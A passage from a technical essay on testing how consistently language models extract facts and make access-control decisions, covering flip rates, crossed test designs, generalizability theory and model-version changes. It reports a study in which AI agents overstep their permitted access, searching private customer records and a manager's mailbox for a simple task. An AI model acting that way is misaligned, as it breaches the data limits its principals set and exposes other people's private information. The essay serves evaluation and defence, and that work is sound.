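Other evidence favours smaller units. In *Time to REFLECT* (2026), models found more errors in the work of research agents when they judged one step or passage at a time. But that study divided the text rather than the question, so it doesn't show that several narrow questions about one short email are better than a single broad one. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of how models evaluate text, finds that decomposition isn't always better.

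Some terms may be impossible to break down into factual fields. In *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, Fuller (1958) argued against Hart that people rely on a rule's purpose even in cases that look easy. Fuller imagined a law that fines anyone who sleeps in a railway station. Police arrest a passenger who dozed off upright at 3 a.m. while waiting for a delayed train. They also arrest a man who had settled down with a blanket and pillow but had not yet fallen asleep. An extractor with a field called `asleep` would correctly return "yes" for the passenger and "no" for the other man, and the engine would fine the wrong person.

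A designer could add a field for whether someone had settled in for the night, but would probably think of it only after seeing the case. A model that knew the law's purpose might well have judged both men sensibly. But the typed facts make the mistake easy to diagnose, because anyone can see from the record that the observations were right and the rule tested the wrong thing. The legislature can then change the rule.

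When a company can't break a term down, it can still ask the model for one overall judgment, such as whether Dana's bid for the next audit is a legitimate purpose. The company should treat the answer as a decision by the model, even though it arrives in a yes/no field. The answer can block a request or send it to a person, but it should never grant access on its own.

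## How to measure variation at each layer

Once a company has chosen its fields, it can test how consistently a model fills them in and how often an inconsistent value changes who gets access. Sending Dana's email through the system twice is a poor test, because the model might give the same answer both times but a different one if the manager had worded his condition differently or the vendor had updated the model.

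### A crossed test

A better test runs every combination of case, wording, model version and repeat. Statisticians call this design crossed.

1. Choose N past requests and have people record the correct facts for each. Include many that the policy should refuse.
2. Prepare P wordings of each request's text, counting the original. Use the same recipes for every case, such as moving the condition to the front.
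3. Send each wording to V model versions, R times each, with the settings of the live system. Mix up the order and spread the runs over several days.
4. Store the facts, the decision, the raw output, the time and the exact version for every run.

With 600 cases, four wordings, two versions and three runs, the company makes 600 × 4 × 2 × 3 = 14,400 extractions. With the shared recipes, the company can check whether one kind of rewording causes problems across many cases.

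The timing of the runs matters because a model service can temporarily perform worse than usual. *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (2026) estimated its noise from two runs, and acknowledges that a degraded period during one of them would look the same as a model that changes its answers more often. *The Dice Roll Method* (Żatuchin, 2026), a protocol for auditing the brands that models recommend, warns that providers can also change the infrastructure behind a model without changing its version name.

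Repeated runs are necessary even at a temperature of zero, a setting that makes a model always choose the most likely next piece of text. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) used this setting with five models that judge whether AI agents acted safely. Pairs of identical requests still received different verdicts 0.7% to 6.8% of the time, depending on the model. The setting can also hide uncertainty, because a model that is almost evenly split between two answers may return the same one every time (Messing, 2026, *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*).

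### Replacing one layer at a time

If a second model makes the decision, a changed decision could come from either layer. The company can find out which by replacing the judge's input or the judge itself.

| Facts supplied | Judgment layer | What the test measures |
|---|---|---|
| fresh extraction each time | model | variation from both layers together |
| one stored set, supplied repeatedly | model | variation in judgment alone |
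| fresh extraction each time | fixed policy | variation in extraction, as it affects decisions |
| facts that people have verified | model | the judge's errors when the facts are right |

This works only if the judge receives nothing except the facts. If it also reads the email, its decision can depend on wording that the facts don't record.

For a single case, let D be 1 if the system permits the request and 0 if it doesn't, and let F be the extracted facts. The law of total variance then divides the variation in D between the layers:

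```
Var(D) = E[Var(D | F)] + Var(E[D | F])
```

The first term is the variation in decisions when the facts stay the same, averaged over the sets of facts that the extractor produces. The second is the variation in the average decision from one set of facts to another. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, uses the same law to separate the noise in a model's repeated answers from the differences between test questions.

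Suppose the extractor reads the manager's approval as conditional in 90% of runs and unconditional in 10%. A model judge permits the request 2% of the time when it receives "conditional" and 95% of the time when it receives "unconditional".

```
Judgment:    0.9 × 0.02 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.022
Extraction:  0.9 × 0.1 × (0.95 − 0.02)²            = 0.078
Total:                                               0.100
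```

Extraction causes 78% of the variance here. If the company replaces the judge with Cedar, the first term becomes zero and all the remaining variance comes from extraction, because Cedar always makes the same decision on the same facts. But the total variance falls only to 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, because Cedar permits the request every time the approval is misread.

### Flip rates

Variance is hard to picture, so it helps to convert it into a flip rate, the probability that two evaluations of the same case give different answers. If the system permits a request with probability p, two independent runs disagree when the first permits and the second denies, or the reverse:

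```
flip rate = p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p)
```

The flip rate is twice the variance, so it divides between the layers in the same proportions. With the model judge above, p is 0.113 and the flip rate is about 20%, of which extraction contributes about 16 percentage points.

The company doesn't know p and has to estimate the flip rate from its runs. If B runs produce B₁ permits and B₀ denials, the unbiased estimate is the share of pairs of runs that disagree:

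```
estimated flip rate = 2·B₀·B₁ / (B(B − 1))
```

Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, subtract the flip rate from one to measure how consistently classifiers trained on different samples of the same data treat a person. Putting the observed share of permits, p, into 2p(1 − p) underestimates the flip rate. For one permit and four denials, the formula gives 32%, but four of the ten pairs of runs disagree, which is 40%. With two runs per case, the formula gives half the flip rate on average. Adding cases doesn't help, as Wang explains for a similar estimate, because every case has the same bias.

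Counting pairs also works for fields with more than two values, such as the five-valued `approval`. The company should count pairs for each fact as well as for the decision. If the value for Dana's email alternates between "conditional" and "unclear", she never gets access, but her request sometimes goes to legal and sometimes back to her manager.

An average can hide a few cases that the system decides almost at random. When Cooper and colleagues studied a dataset on reoffending, the predictions for nearly a quarter of the people were about as consistent as coin tosses. The company should therefore list its least stable cases and have someone read them.

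To measure the effect of a rewording, let p be the probability of a permit with the original wording and q the probability with the new one. One run of each will disagree with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). Some of that disagreement would occur between identical requests anyway, so the company subtracts the average flip rate of the two wordings:

```
p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) − [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] = (p − q)²
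```

The result is the extra disagreement due to the paraphrase. The same calculation works for a version change, with p and q as the probabilities for the old and new versions. In practice, the company should count disagreeing pairs between the two conditions and subtract those within each, because squaring the difference between observed shares adds noise to the result.

Weng and colleagues use nearly the same measure, which they call the excess flip rate. They reworded the judge's safety policy without changing the evidence, measured how often the verdicts changed, and subtracted the rerun rate for the original wording only. The result can be negative if a new wording produces steadier verdicts. Without the subtraction, GPT-5.4-mini would have looked like the least stable model, because it changed 7% to 9% of its verdicts after a rewording, but it also changed 6.8% when nothing had been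 reworded.

Squaring makes small shifts look harmless. If a new version raises the chance of a wrong permit from 2% to 12%, the extra disagreement is only 1%, the square of that 10-point change. The company should report the change in the permit rate alongside the extra disagreement.

### Dana's request with a 2% error rate

Mistakes about facts can turn into mistakes about access. Suppose, for illustration, that the model misreads each of the three text facts in Dana's case (approval, purpose and export) in 2% of runs, independently of the others. Each misreading changes a value that satisfies the Cedar rule into one that doesn't, or the reverse. Both facts from the company's records are correct.

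If all three conditions hold, Dana should get access, but a single misreading denies it. The chance of a false denial is 1 − 0.98³ = 5.88%. Two runs disagree 2 × 0.0588 × 0.9412 = 11.1% of the time, even though each fact alone has a flip rate of only 3.9% and the policy is deterministic.

If one condition fails, as in the manager's real email, Dana gets access only if the model misreads that fact and reads the other two correctly. The chance is 0.02 × 0.98² = 1.92%. If two conditions fail, the model has to misread both and read the third correctly, and the chance drops to 0.02² × 0.98 = 0.04%.

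| True facts | Correct decision | Wrong decision | Two runs disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| all three conditions hold | permit | 5.88% | 11.1% |
| one fails | deny | 1.92% | 3.8% |
| two fail | deny | 0.04% | 0.08% |

A rule that requires every condition to hold therefore tends to err towards denial. It is most likely to wrongly approve a request like Dana's, which fails only one condition.

The 0.04% estimate depends heavily on the two errors being independent. If one confusing sentence leads the model to misread both failed conditions, the chance of a false permit could be as high as 2%. The company can check for this by counting how often two values in its stored facts are wrong in the same run.

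Repeated runs can also reduce errors. If the company runs the extraction three times and takes the majority decision, the result is wrong only when at least two runs are wrong. For an error rate e per run, this happens with probability 3e² − 2e³, which cuts false denials from 5.88% to about 1.0%. Taking the majority for each fact before applying the rule lowers the error rate per fact from 2% to 0.12%, and false denials to 0.35%, with the same three runs.

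Measuring the flip rate and taking a majority vote don't help when the model makes the same mistake every time. Suppose, for each fact, 2% of emails contain a phrase that the model always misreads. The system still wrongly denies 5.88% of the requests it should permit, but the flip rate is zero and a majority vote changes nothing. Voting can also increase errors. If the model misreads a particular email 60% of the time, the majority of three runs is wrong 65% of the time. More generally, Wang points out that voting finds the right answer only when that answer is the most likely one.

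A second model helps only if it makes different mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) examined the errors that a classifier called Jev was most confident about. Language models repeated Jev's answer in 96.0% of their verdicts on these items, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. So even when its models agree, the company has to compare their extractions with facts that people have verified.

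### Which source of variation matters most

Each flip rate compares two conditions. Generalizability theory, a method from educational testing, analyses all the conditions together and estimates how much each contributes to the variation. Brennan's *An NCME Instructional Module on Generalizability Theory* (2025, first published in 1992) introduces the method with an invented writing test in which every person answers several essay prompts and several raters mark every essay. Prompts and raters are facets, which are sets of conditions the tester would accept as interchangeable.

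Brennan divides the variance of a single mark into seven components:

| Component | Variance | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| person | 0.25 | people differ in writing ability |
| prompt | 0.06 | some prompts are harder for everyone |
| rater | 0.02 | some raters are stricter with everyone |
| person × prompt | 0.15 | prompts rank people differently |
| person × rater | 0.04 | raters rank people differently |
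| prompt × rater | 0.00 | raters' strictness depends on the prompt |
| residual | 0.12 | everything else |

The variance components come from mean squares, which measure the variation associated with each effect but also include noise from other effects. For example, to estimate the person × prompt component, one subtracts the residual mean square from the person × prompt mean square and divides by the number of raters. Standard statistical software does this calculation.

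The first stage, a generalizability study, estimates these components. The second, a decision study, uses them to plan a better test by dividing each component by the number of conditions averaged over. With three prompts and two raters, the person × prompt component falls to 0.15/3 = 0.05 and the residual to 0.12/6 = 0.02. All the components except "person" add up to an error variance of 0.12, so the dependability of a person's average mark is 0.25/(0.25 + 0.12) = 0.68. If six raters marked one essay per person instead, each person would still receive six marks, but dependability would be only 0.51, because the choice of prompt matters more than the choice of rater.

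For access decisions, cases replace people, and wordings and model versions replace prompts and raters. Repeated runs add an eighth component because they separate run-to-run noise from the three-way interaction, which Brennan's residual combines. A large case × wording component means that rewording changes the decisions on particular requests. A large version component means that one version grants more access overall. Brennan leaves such overall shifts out of the error when a test only ranks people. For an access system, the error must include them, because a version that grants too much access overall may still rank requests perfectly.

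*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) applies the theory to language models that mark learners' English. It uses simulated data to illustrate the method, so its figures don't describe any real model. Repeated runs of a single prompt and model agreed closely, with a typical score of 0.93 out of 1, but the reliability of one mark for ranking learners fell to 0.74 once the calculation allowed for other prompts and models. Five runs raised it to 0.78, while four calls spread over two prompts and two models raised it to 0.88. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) studied real models from seven providers and found that differences between the texts accounted for only 34.4% of the variation in the models' scores.

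Dana's company should treat its paraphrases as a sample from a much larger set, because it can't predict how managers will phrase their emails. It should treat the model version as fixed, because it chooses the version and doesn't need to know how an average one would behave. Messing makes the same distinction between prompt wordings and models.

Messing also explains that a very large test can mislead if it uses a single wording or a single model, because the error from that choice stays the same however many cases the test includes. The usual margin of error still shrinks as cases are added, so it eventually excludes the true value. Messing recommends running a small crossed pilot to find the sources of variance before paying for the full test. In one safety benchmark, using three prompts and three judges cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Adding more prompts and eight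 repeats cut it by only another 5% at 120 times the cost.

No fixed number of runs suits every test. Żatuchin originally recommended standard numbers but withdrew them after finding that they came from synthetic data. The replacement rule uses a pilot:

```
runs needed = 4 × (variance between runs) / (variance between cases)
```

This gives a reliability of 0.8, but the number of runs needed depends on which cases the pilot includes. One or two runs were enough for 250 very different questions, but five runs reached only 0.27 for five versions of one question. A company could therefore reach 0.8 easily by testing a mix of obvious permits and obvious denials. For access decisions, the flip rate and the error rates on difficult cases are better targets.

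Permit and deny decisions are binary, but these formulas were designed for scores on a scale. In the NIST publication *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) recommend generalized linear mixed models, which can handle yes/no results directly and separate differences between questions from inconsistency on the same question. NIST's summary of that work, *New Report*, describes two sets of reasoning problems on which models averaged about 83%. The average alone doesn't show that the models were more consistent on each individual problem in one set than in the other.

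### Checking the paraphrases

A changed answer counts against the model only if the rewording kept the facts the same. Rewording an approval can easily change the facts by accident, because a condition can depend on one small word.

| Email | Role in the test | Correct value of `approval` |
|---|---|---|
| "Fine by me once legal has signed off." | original | conditional |
| "Once legal has signed off, fine by me." | paraphrase | conditional |
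| "I'm happy with this, subject to legal's sign-off." | paraphrase | conditional |
| "Fine by me. Legal still has to sign off." | rejected | people may disagree |
| "Fine by me now that legal has signed off." | edit that should change the answer | unconditional |

The rejected email could be read as setting a condition, or as giving approval and mentioning a separate task. The company would be blaming the model for an ambiguity that the test's designers introduced if it kept this email as a paraphrase.

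Weng and colleagues asked three annotators to compare each rewritten policy with the original on six points, including scope, exceptions and risk tolerance. A rewrite counted as equivalent only if all three agreed that it preserved all six. About 97% passed on the first attempt, and the researchers replaced the rest.

A simpler check for Dana's company is to have two people who have seen neither the original email nor any model output each fill in the schema from the paraphrase alone. The company keeps the paraphrase if both arrive at the verified facts. The check needs to happen before the model runs, because otherwise someone may be tempted to discard the paraphrases the model got wrong. Kishore also warns that near-identical paraphrases make a model look steadier than it is.

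Strict checking leaves only texts that people find clear, but real managers also write unclear emails. The company should test these separately, with "unclear" as the correct value.

Paraphrases alone can't show that a model reads the evidence. An extractor that returned "conditional" for every email would have a flip rate of zero. The company should also test small edits that should change the answer, like replacing "once" with "now that". Weng and colleagues similarly gave their judges a strict and a lenient version of the same policy. Between 32% and 71% of verdicts changed, almost all in the expected direction, so the judges were at least responding to the policy. For Dana's company, the most important edits add a condition to a clean approval, because an extractor that misses the condition gives someone access.

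The company also needs a rule for counting malformed outputs. Many of Gemini 3 Flash's replies to reworded policies weren't valid JSON. Its excess flip rate was 7.6% when Weng and colleagues left these replies out and 26.6% when they counted each one as a flip. The company should report the rate both ways and record how the live system would handle a malformed reply. The system should deny the request or ask a person.

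### Comparing two model versions

When a vendor releases a new version, the company should run it and the old one on the same cases. Some emails are harder than others, and a paired comparison keeps that difference from hiding the change between versions. Wang calculates the benefit for a test of 164 programming questions. If two models answer separate sets of questions, their scores typically have to differ by 11 percentage points before chance is an unlikely explanation. If they answer the same questions and their scores are averaged over repeated answers, two to four points are enough.

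The simplest paired test is the sign test, which ignores every case that both versions get right or both get wrong. If neither version is better, each remaining case is equally likely to favour either one.

Suppose the company tests 300 requests that the policy should permit and 300 that it should deny. The new version differs from the old one only in correcting 18 false denials and making six new false permits, so it is right in 18 of the 24 cases where the two differ. If each version were equally likely to be right in those cases, a split at least that uneven would occur only 2.3% of the time. On this evidence, the company would upgrade.

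On the 300 requests that the policy should deny, however, all six changed cases favour the old version. If neither version were better, all six would favour the same version only 3.1% of the time. The new version is more accurate overall but more likely to release data to the wrong person. The company should therefore report false permits and false denials separately and set a limit for each. *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026) reports its flips by direction, with 88 from deny to approve and 106 from approve to deny.

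### How many cases are enough

In the 600-case design, each version processes the 300 requests that the policy should deny in four wordings, three times each. That produces 3,600 decisions, but they are not 3,600 independent pieces of evidence, because a model that misreads an email once will probably misread it again. If there are m decisions per case and ρ is the correlation between them, the effective number is:

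```
effective number = total decisions / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)
```

With m = 12 and ρ = 0.5, the 3,600 decisions provide as much information as about 554 independent ones. If the model always gives the same answer for a case, they provide as much as 300.

A bootstrap clustered by case handles this without an estimate of ρ. A program draws 300 cases at random from the 300, allowing repeats, and keeps all the decisions for each case together. It recalculates the error rate, repeats the process 10,000 times, and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. Weng's team resampled whole items this way, as did Rao and Callison-Burch. If many emails come from one manager or follow one template, the company should keep those emails together too.

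The bootstrap fails when there are no errors, since every resample also has none. The company can instead ask how high the true error rate e could be while still leaving a 5% chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials:

```
(1 − e)ⁿ = 0.05,  so  e ≈ 3/n
```

After 300 trials without a false permit, the company can be 95% confident that the false-permit rate is below about 1%. To be equally confident that the rate is below 0.1%, it needs about 3,000 trials without one. *When Names Change Verdicts* (2026), which tests whether irrelevant details alter models' decisions, likewise reported an interval that reached 3.4% where it found no flips.

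Small tests can easily miss a serious problem. With the 1.92% false-permit rate from Dana's example, a test of 100 requests like hers would find no errors about 14% of the time. The precision of the measured rate depends on how many of the tested requests the policy should deny. If the company picked 300 past requests at random and only 30 of them deserved a denial, a perfect score on those 30 would still allow a false-permit rate of up to 9.5%. This is why the test should include extra requests that deserve a denial, though the company must then adjust for the real mix of requests when it estimates the overall error rate.

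The bound applies only to future requests that resemble the tested ones, so it doesn't cover an attacker, who can try many wordings in private and send only the one that works.

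## What repeated runs, paraphrases and version changes have shown

Researchers have measured how models' answers vary across repeated runs, paraphrases and version changes, but mostly on tasks other than access control, such as insurance claims, scientific papers and start-up pitches. Most tested how a model judges a case, and few tested how it extracts facts. Their results still give a company some idea of which changes to worry about first.

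### Why identical requests can get different answers

At a temperature of zero, Dana's email ought to produce the same facts every time. But the scores that a model gives to the possible next pieces of text can change slightly between runs, because computers round numbers and the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. The effect is easy to see with only three significant digits:

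```
(1000 + 4) + 4  →  1000 + 4  →  1000
1000 + (4 + 4)  →  1000 + 8  →  1010
```

Real processors keep more digits, so their discrepancies are far smaller.

In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, attributed the changing order to the server's workload. A server handles requests in batches, and the size of the batch affects how it carries out the sums. Dana's email might share a batch with three other requests on Monday and thirty on Tuesday. The lab argued against a common theory that the main cause is many processor cores working at once and finishing unpredictably. In the passages that Willison (2025) quotes, it points out that a typical pass through a model usually contains no additions that depend on which core finishes first.

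A change in the last digits of the model's scores can reverse the order of "conditional" and "unconditional" only when the two are almost tied. A long answer can then diverge completely, because each piece of text depends on the ones before it.

Engineers can fix this by making the software compute sums the same way at every batch size, and the lab has published code that does so. A company that runs its own model can use such software, but a customer of a hosted model depends on the provider. If runs repeated exactly, an auditor could replay an extraction, though the extraction could still be wrong.

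### Steady verdicts and shifting reasons

In *The Stability Trap*, Shergadwala (2026) measured how consistently models answer yes/no questions about a document. The task was human resources auditing, not access control. Four models wrote 320 performance reviews and career statements, and each model then checked every document 90 times at temperature zero. Many of the questions resemble the yes/no fields of an extraction layer, but others require judgment, such as whether the tone is constructive.

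The verdicts hardly changed between runs, with average agreement of 99.3% or higher for every group of questions. The reasons changed much more. Shergadwala grouped each model's justifications by meaning and calculated the share of runs in the largest group.

| Question about the document | Runs giving the most common reason |
|---|---|
| Is it at most 200 words long? | 19% |
| Is the career vision action-oriented? | 35% |
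| Is the tone constructive? | 71% |
| Does it include at least two project examples? | 96% |
| Does it contain the required phrase about an area for growth? | 99% |

A model might report 185 words in one run and 192 in the next, and pass the document both times, so the verdicts alone wouldn't show that it can't count words reliably. The low score for "action-oriented" is less worrying, because a model that cites "transform" in one run and "lead" in another may be right both times. Shergadwala recommends using code for anything that code can check. For Dana's company, that would include comparing dates and confirming that a quotation appears in the email.

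Verdicts were slightly more consistent on matters of taste than on checkable facts. For the career statements, agreement was 99.99% on the subjective questions and 99.30% on the objective ones. A company therefore can't use consistency across runs to tell whether a field requires a fact or a judgment.

The study also shows that kappa, which measures agreement corrected for chance, can be low even when raw agreement is high. On one question, the models agreed with themselves 99.8% of the time, but kappa was only 0.52. Almost every verdict was the same, so chance alone would have produced nearly perfect agreement. Dana's company would see the same effect in its export field if almost nobody asked for an export, so it should report raw agreement as well as kappa.

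An average can also look steady while individual cases change. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) is closer to access control. It tests whether agents stay within their permitted access when a tempting shortcut is available. In one example, an agent has to draft a follow-up email and already has the contact record it needs, but it also searches private customer records and a manager's mailbox. Across 13 models and 648 tasks, the share of runs in which the agent overstepped ranged from 3% to 61%, depending on the model. Each model's rate had a standard deviation of less than 0.02 across runs, which Cao and colleagues describe as stable.

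But an average over 648 tasks would be about that steady even if a fair coin decided every task:

```
√(0.5 × 0.5 / 648) ≈ 0.0196
```

The figure therefore doesn't show whether an agent that oversteps on a task will do so again on that task. The study also tested how agents behave when nothing stops them, rather than how well a model extracts facts or applies a policy.

### Repeated judgments on frozen records

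Park, Sayom and colleagues (2026), in *PACT*, came closer to the two-layer design. Their system decides whether a finding about a released dataset conflicts with what the dataset's owners promised. This is a data governance task, which is related to access control.

One of their cases concerns MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV, two hospital databases with some patients in common. According to the documentation, each release has newly generated patient identifiers. The researchers nevertheless used demographic details and laboratory results to match more than 97% of the records they had found in both releases. In their reading, this breaks no promise, because the promise covers only new identifiers, not whether records can be matched using other data. The correct label is "no applicable commitment". The system can also label a finding "consistent", "contradictory" or "unresolved".

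Each fact in this system is a record containing a statement from the documentation, its source passage, its scope and its role, such as a promise about an outcome or a description of a procedure. Six AI sessions first built such records independently and used them to judge the findings, and all six agreed on the six most important decisions. Park and colleagues then tested the judgment layer by giving Claude Sonnet 5.5 frozen records in six new sessions for each of three sources.

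| Source of the records | Decisions preserved | Sessions that preserved all six |
|---|---|---|
| Manually reviewed | 30 of 36 | 3 of 6 |
| Extracted with a DeepSeek model | 35 of 36 | 5 of 6 |
| Extracted with a Qwen model | 36 of 36 | 6 of 6 |

Together, the model-extracted records preserved 71 of 72 decisions, but this doesn't clearly show that they outperform manual review, because the sessions didn't receive comparable inputs. Every session that used extracted records received the same 213 or 223 records. Of the six sessions that used reviewed records, three received between 41 and 52, and the other three received five. The six decisions lost with reviewed records all came from three sessions in which Claude labelled two MIMIC findings "unresolved", because it was unclear what a record's statement that the releases "cannot be linked" covered. AI sessions had also drafted the reviewed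 records, so the experiment didn't compare models with people working alone.

Before running these sessions, the researchers set two conditions for replacing the reviewed records. Both sets of extracted records had to preserve all six decisions in every session, and their most common answers had to match those from the reviewed records. One DeepSeek session broke the first condition, and the second wasn't met either, so the researchers kept the reviewed records. The experiment had no independently verified answers. A decision counted as preserved if Claude agreed with the earlier sessions, so even preserving 72 out of 72 decisions wouldn't have shown that the extracted records were more accurate.

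The repeated sessions don't measure variation in extraction, because each extraction model processed the documents only once. But comparing the two models' records shows that the extracted facts can differ even when the decision is the same. DeepSeek classified one sentence about linking as a promise about an outcome, while Qwen classified it as background. Both sets of records led to "unresolved", but for different reasons. When the researchers changed one rule of interpretation, the Qwen records led to "consistent" and the DeepSeek records still led to "unresolved". If Dana's company compares only decisions between runs, it can miss a difference like this until the next policy change makes the decisions differ.

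### Nested exceptions and a rule engine

Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, tested the judgment layer with the same facts each time. All three work for Aethis, which develops the rule engine they compared with language models and is using it in a UK immigration pilot. They therefore have a commercial interest in the result, though they have published their test cases and software.

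Their benchmark covers eligibility decisions, which, like access control decisions, apply a written rule to typed facts to reach a yes or no. It contains 99 cases on two requirements for British citizenship, 68 on an invented law for spacecraft crews and 58 on construction insurance. Each model received the text of the rules and a list of facts, such as an age of 59 and 1,000 flight hours.

The leading models made no mistakes on the citizenship cases. They had more trouble with exceptions to exceptions. Under the spacecraft law, a crew member needs 500 flight hours and a pilot's licence. People aged 60 or over are exempt, unless the mission is orbital. Anyone with at least 1,000 hours is exempt whatever the mission. The general pattern is that A is required unless B applies, C can revoke B, and D overrides everything:

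```
General:     A || (B && !C) || D

Spacecraft:  (hours >= 500 && licence)
             || (age >= 60 && !orbital)
             || hours >= 1000
```

A 59-year-old with 1,000 hours and no licence fails the first two lines but satisfies the third, and so meets the requirement. Claude Opus 4.6 answered "ineligible" every time. Simpson and colleagues found that most of the models treated the exemption for experienced pilots as if it depended on age.

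The Aethis engine uses a language model only to draft the rules from the legal text. Software then compiles the rules into logical constraints, and a solver applies them to each person's facts. The routes to eligibility are joined by "or", so failing one doesn't prevent a person from qualifying through another.

| System | Spacecraft cases correct, March 2026 (of 68) | April 2026 (of 68) |
|---|---|---|
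| Aethis engine | 68 | 68 |
| GPT-5.4 | 68 | not retested |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | not tested | 68 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61 | 67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 62 | 60 |

In all seven of its mistakes in March, Opus 4.6 denied someone who qualified. It gave no correct answers in 70 more attempts at these cases, ten for each. With 95% confidence, the chance of a correct answer on any one attempt was below 4.19%. The flip rate on these cases was zero, so a majority vote would have confirmed every mistake.

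A month later, a test with the same model name, prompt and software produced 67 correct answers. GPT-5.4 also got two insurance cases right that it had failed in March, while Sonnet 4.6 made two more mistakes on the spacecraft cases than before. Chance probably doesn't explain the change for Opus, given the 70 failures. The provider may have changed how it ran the model without announcing it. The testing may also have been at fault, since the team had earlier corrected one result because its software cut off some answers, and had withdrawn another that it couldn't reproduce. In either case, a company that had approved Opus 4.6 based on the March figures would have been relying on results that no longer held in April.

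A revised prompt, meant to fix the mistakes, told Opus to consider each exemption separately. False denials fell from seven to four, but the model now approved 20 people who didn't qualify, including some with 499 flight hours. Its score dropped from 61 to 44. This was the only such prompt tested, so another might work better. Still, this change would be dangerous in an access policy, because wrong approvals are harder to notice than wrong denials.

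The engine's perfect score is weaker evidence than it seems, because the benchmark's correct answers come from the same rules that the engine runs. Simpson and colleagues say they guarantee only that the engine executes its rules correctly, not that it has the right legal text or that the drafted rules match the law's meaning.

The models' scores are also out of date. Even in April, one configuration of GPT-5.4 matched the engine on 20 harder insurance cases, while three other model configurations scored 18 or 19. The more lasting result is that answers changed even though the model name stayed the same.

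### Rewording the question

*Not ready for the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025), a study of legal interpretation, has the most carefully controlled rewordings. It uses 138 invented insurance disputes. In one, Steve's policy covers "car accessories", and an accident damages the GPS unit in his car. The model has to decide whether ordinary speakers would call the unit an accessory. The facts are settled, so the disputes test the judgment layer, though again the task isn't access control.

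The researchers asked about each dispute in nine ways, none of which changes what the policy covers. They asked whether Steve was covered, first with "yes or no" and then with "no or yes", and whether he was not covered. They asked whether the model agreed or disagreed with the statement that he was covered, and with the statement that he wasn't. They also offered the two answers as options A and B, in both orders.

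The 15 models each judged 138 disputes, which makes 2,070 combinations of model and dispute. The model reached the same conclusion under all nine wordings in only nine of these combinations. Replacing "covered" with "not covered" in the "do you agree" question changed the share of disputes judged to be covered by 64 percentage points for Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, and by 46 points for the version trained to follow instructions. GPT-4 was steadier, but it reached the same conclusion under at least eight wordings in only 68 of the 138 disputes.

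Much of this probably comes from models misreading the question. When the question contained a "not", many models answered as if it weren't there. Four of the wordings, three of which involved disagreement or a negated statement, produced about two thirds of the minority answers. GPT-4 gave the same judgment under all the other wordings in 92 disputes, two thirds of the total. None of the models reasoned before answering, and all are now old, so current models would very likely do better, but the study is still a good warning that a question's form can affect the answer.

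Dana's company can largely avoid this problem because it writes the extraction prompt once and uses it for every email. The prompt should ask about conditions in positive terms, and before finalizing it, the company should check whether the order of the allowed values affects the answers. Purushothama and colleagues also warn of "prompt shopping", in which someone rewords a question until the model gives the answer they want. To prevent this, the company can restrict who may edit the prompt and store the prompt version with each set of facts.

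The company doesn't control how managers write, and this study kept the evidence the same. When Weng's team tested safety judges, it also reworded the policy but kept the evidence the same. A low flip rate in either experiment therefore wouldn't show that a model treats "once legal has signed off" and "subject to legal's sign-off" the same way.

*Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026), a preregistered study of decisions on bank customers' complaints, includes the opposite control, in which the edits should change the answer. A model edited the facts in 200 complaints under instructions to leave the wording, tone and errors alone. One edit added a documented mistake by the bank, another made the problem the customer's mistake, and a third multiplied every dollar amount by ten.

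### A new version, and an old name

The largest measured changes come from replacing one model version with another. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, Guo (2026) had models review papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, and counted a rating of 3 or 4 out of 4 as acceptance. Reviewing papers is very different from access control, but it also ends in a decision.

The share of papers accepted fell by 52 percentage points from Claude Opus 4.6 to Opus 5.5 on 183 randomly chosen submissions, and by 53 points from Gemini 3.8 Flash to Gemini 4 Hydrogen on 60. In six further comparisons of the same model pairs, it fell by 43 to 79 points, and no paper moved from rejection to acceptance.

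Rerunning the same version on the main sample of 24 papers changed the outcome for zero to five of them. When five changed, the changes went in both directions and almost cancelled out. The changes between versions all went the same way, so averaging more runs of either version wouldn't have removed them.

The two Opus versions agreed much more closely on which papers were stronger. Their rankings of 57 papers had a correlation of 0.73, even though their acceptance rates on those papers differed by 44 points. The new version was mainly stricter. Guo tried to correct this by telling both versions that the conference accepts about 30% of submissions. Opus 4.6 then accepted 92% and Opus 5.5 accepted 12%. A company that uses a model to decide on access can't assume that a target in the prompt will keep the approval rate steady after an upgrade.

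Guo also traced the source of the change by removing the scores from the reviews and having each version rate its own critiques and the other version's. This splits the fall in acceptance into three parts, shown here in percentage points for 79 papers with Opus and 24 with Gemini.

| Source of the change | Opus | Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| The later version wrote the critique | −35 | −51 |
| The later version rated the critique | +14 | +1 |
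| The version's own review differed from its rating of its own critique | −30 | −21 |
| Total | −51 | −71 |

For both pairs, the largest part came from the critique, the step that resembles extraction. A harsher tone accounted for some of this, but 24 of the 35 points for Opus remained after a neutral rewrite that kept only the technical criticisms. The rewritten critiques from Opus 5.5 listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper, compared with 12 from Opus 4.6. Another model checked these against some of the papers and found that the text supported 83% of the weaknesses listed by the newer version and 87% of those listed by the older one. This suggests that Opus 5.5 changed the verdict mainly by reporting more weaknesses, rather than by inventing them.

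An extraction layer would have the same weakness if its schema included an open-ended list, such as "any concerns about this approval". A newer model might return a longer list, and a policy that denies requests with three or more concerns would become stricter without anyone editing it. A field with five allowed values reduces this risk, but a more cautious model could still return "unclear" where the older one returned "unconditional".

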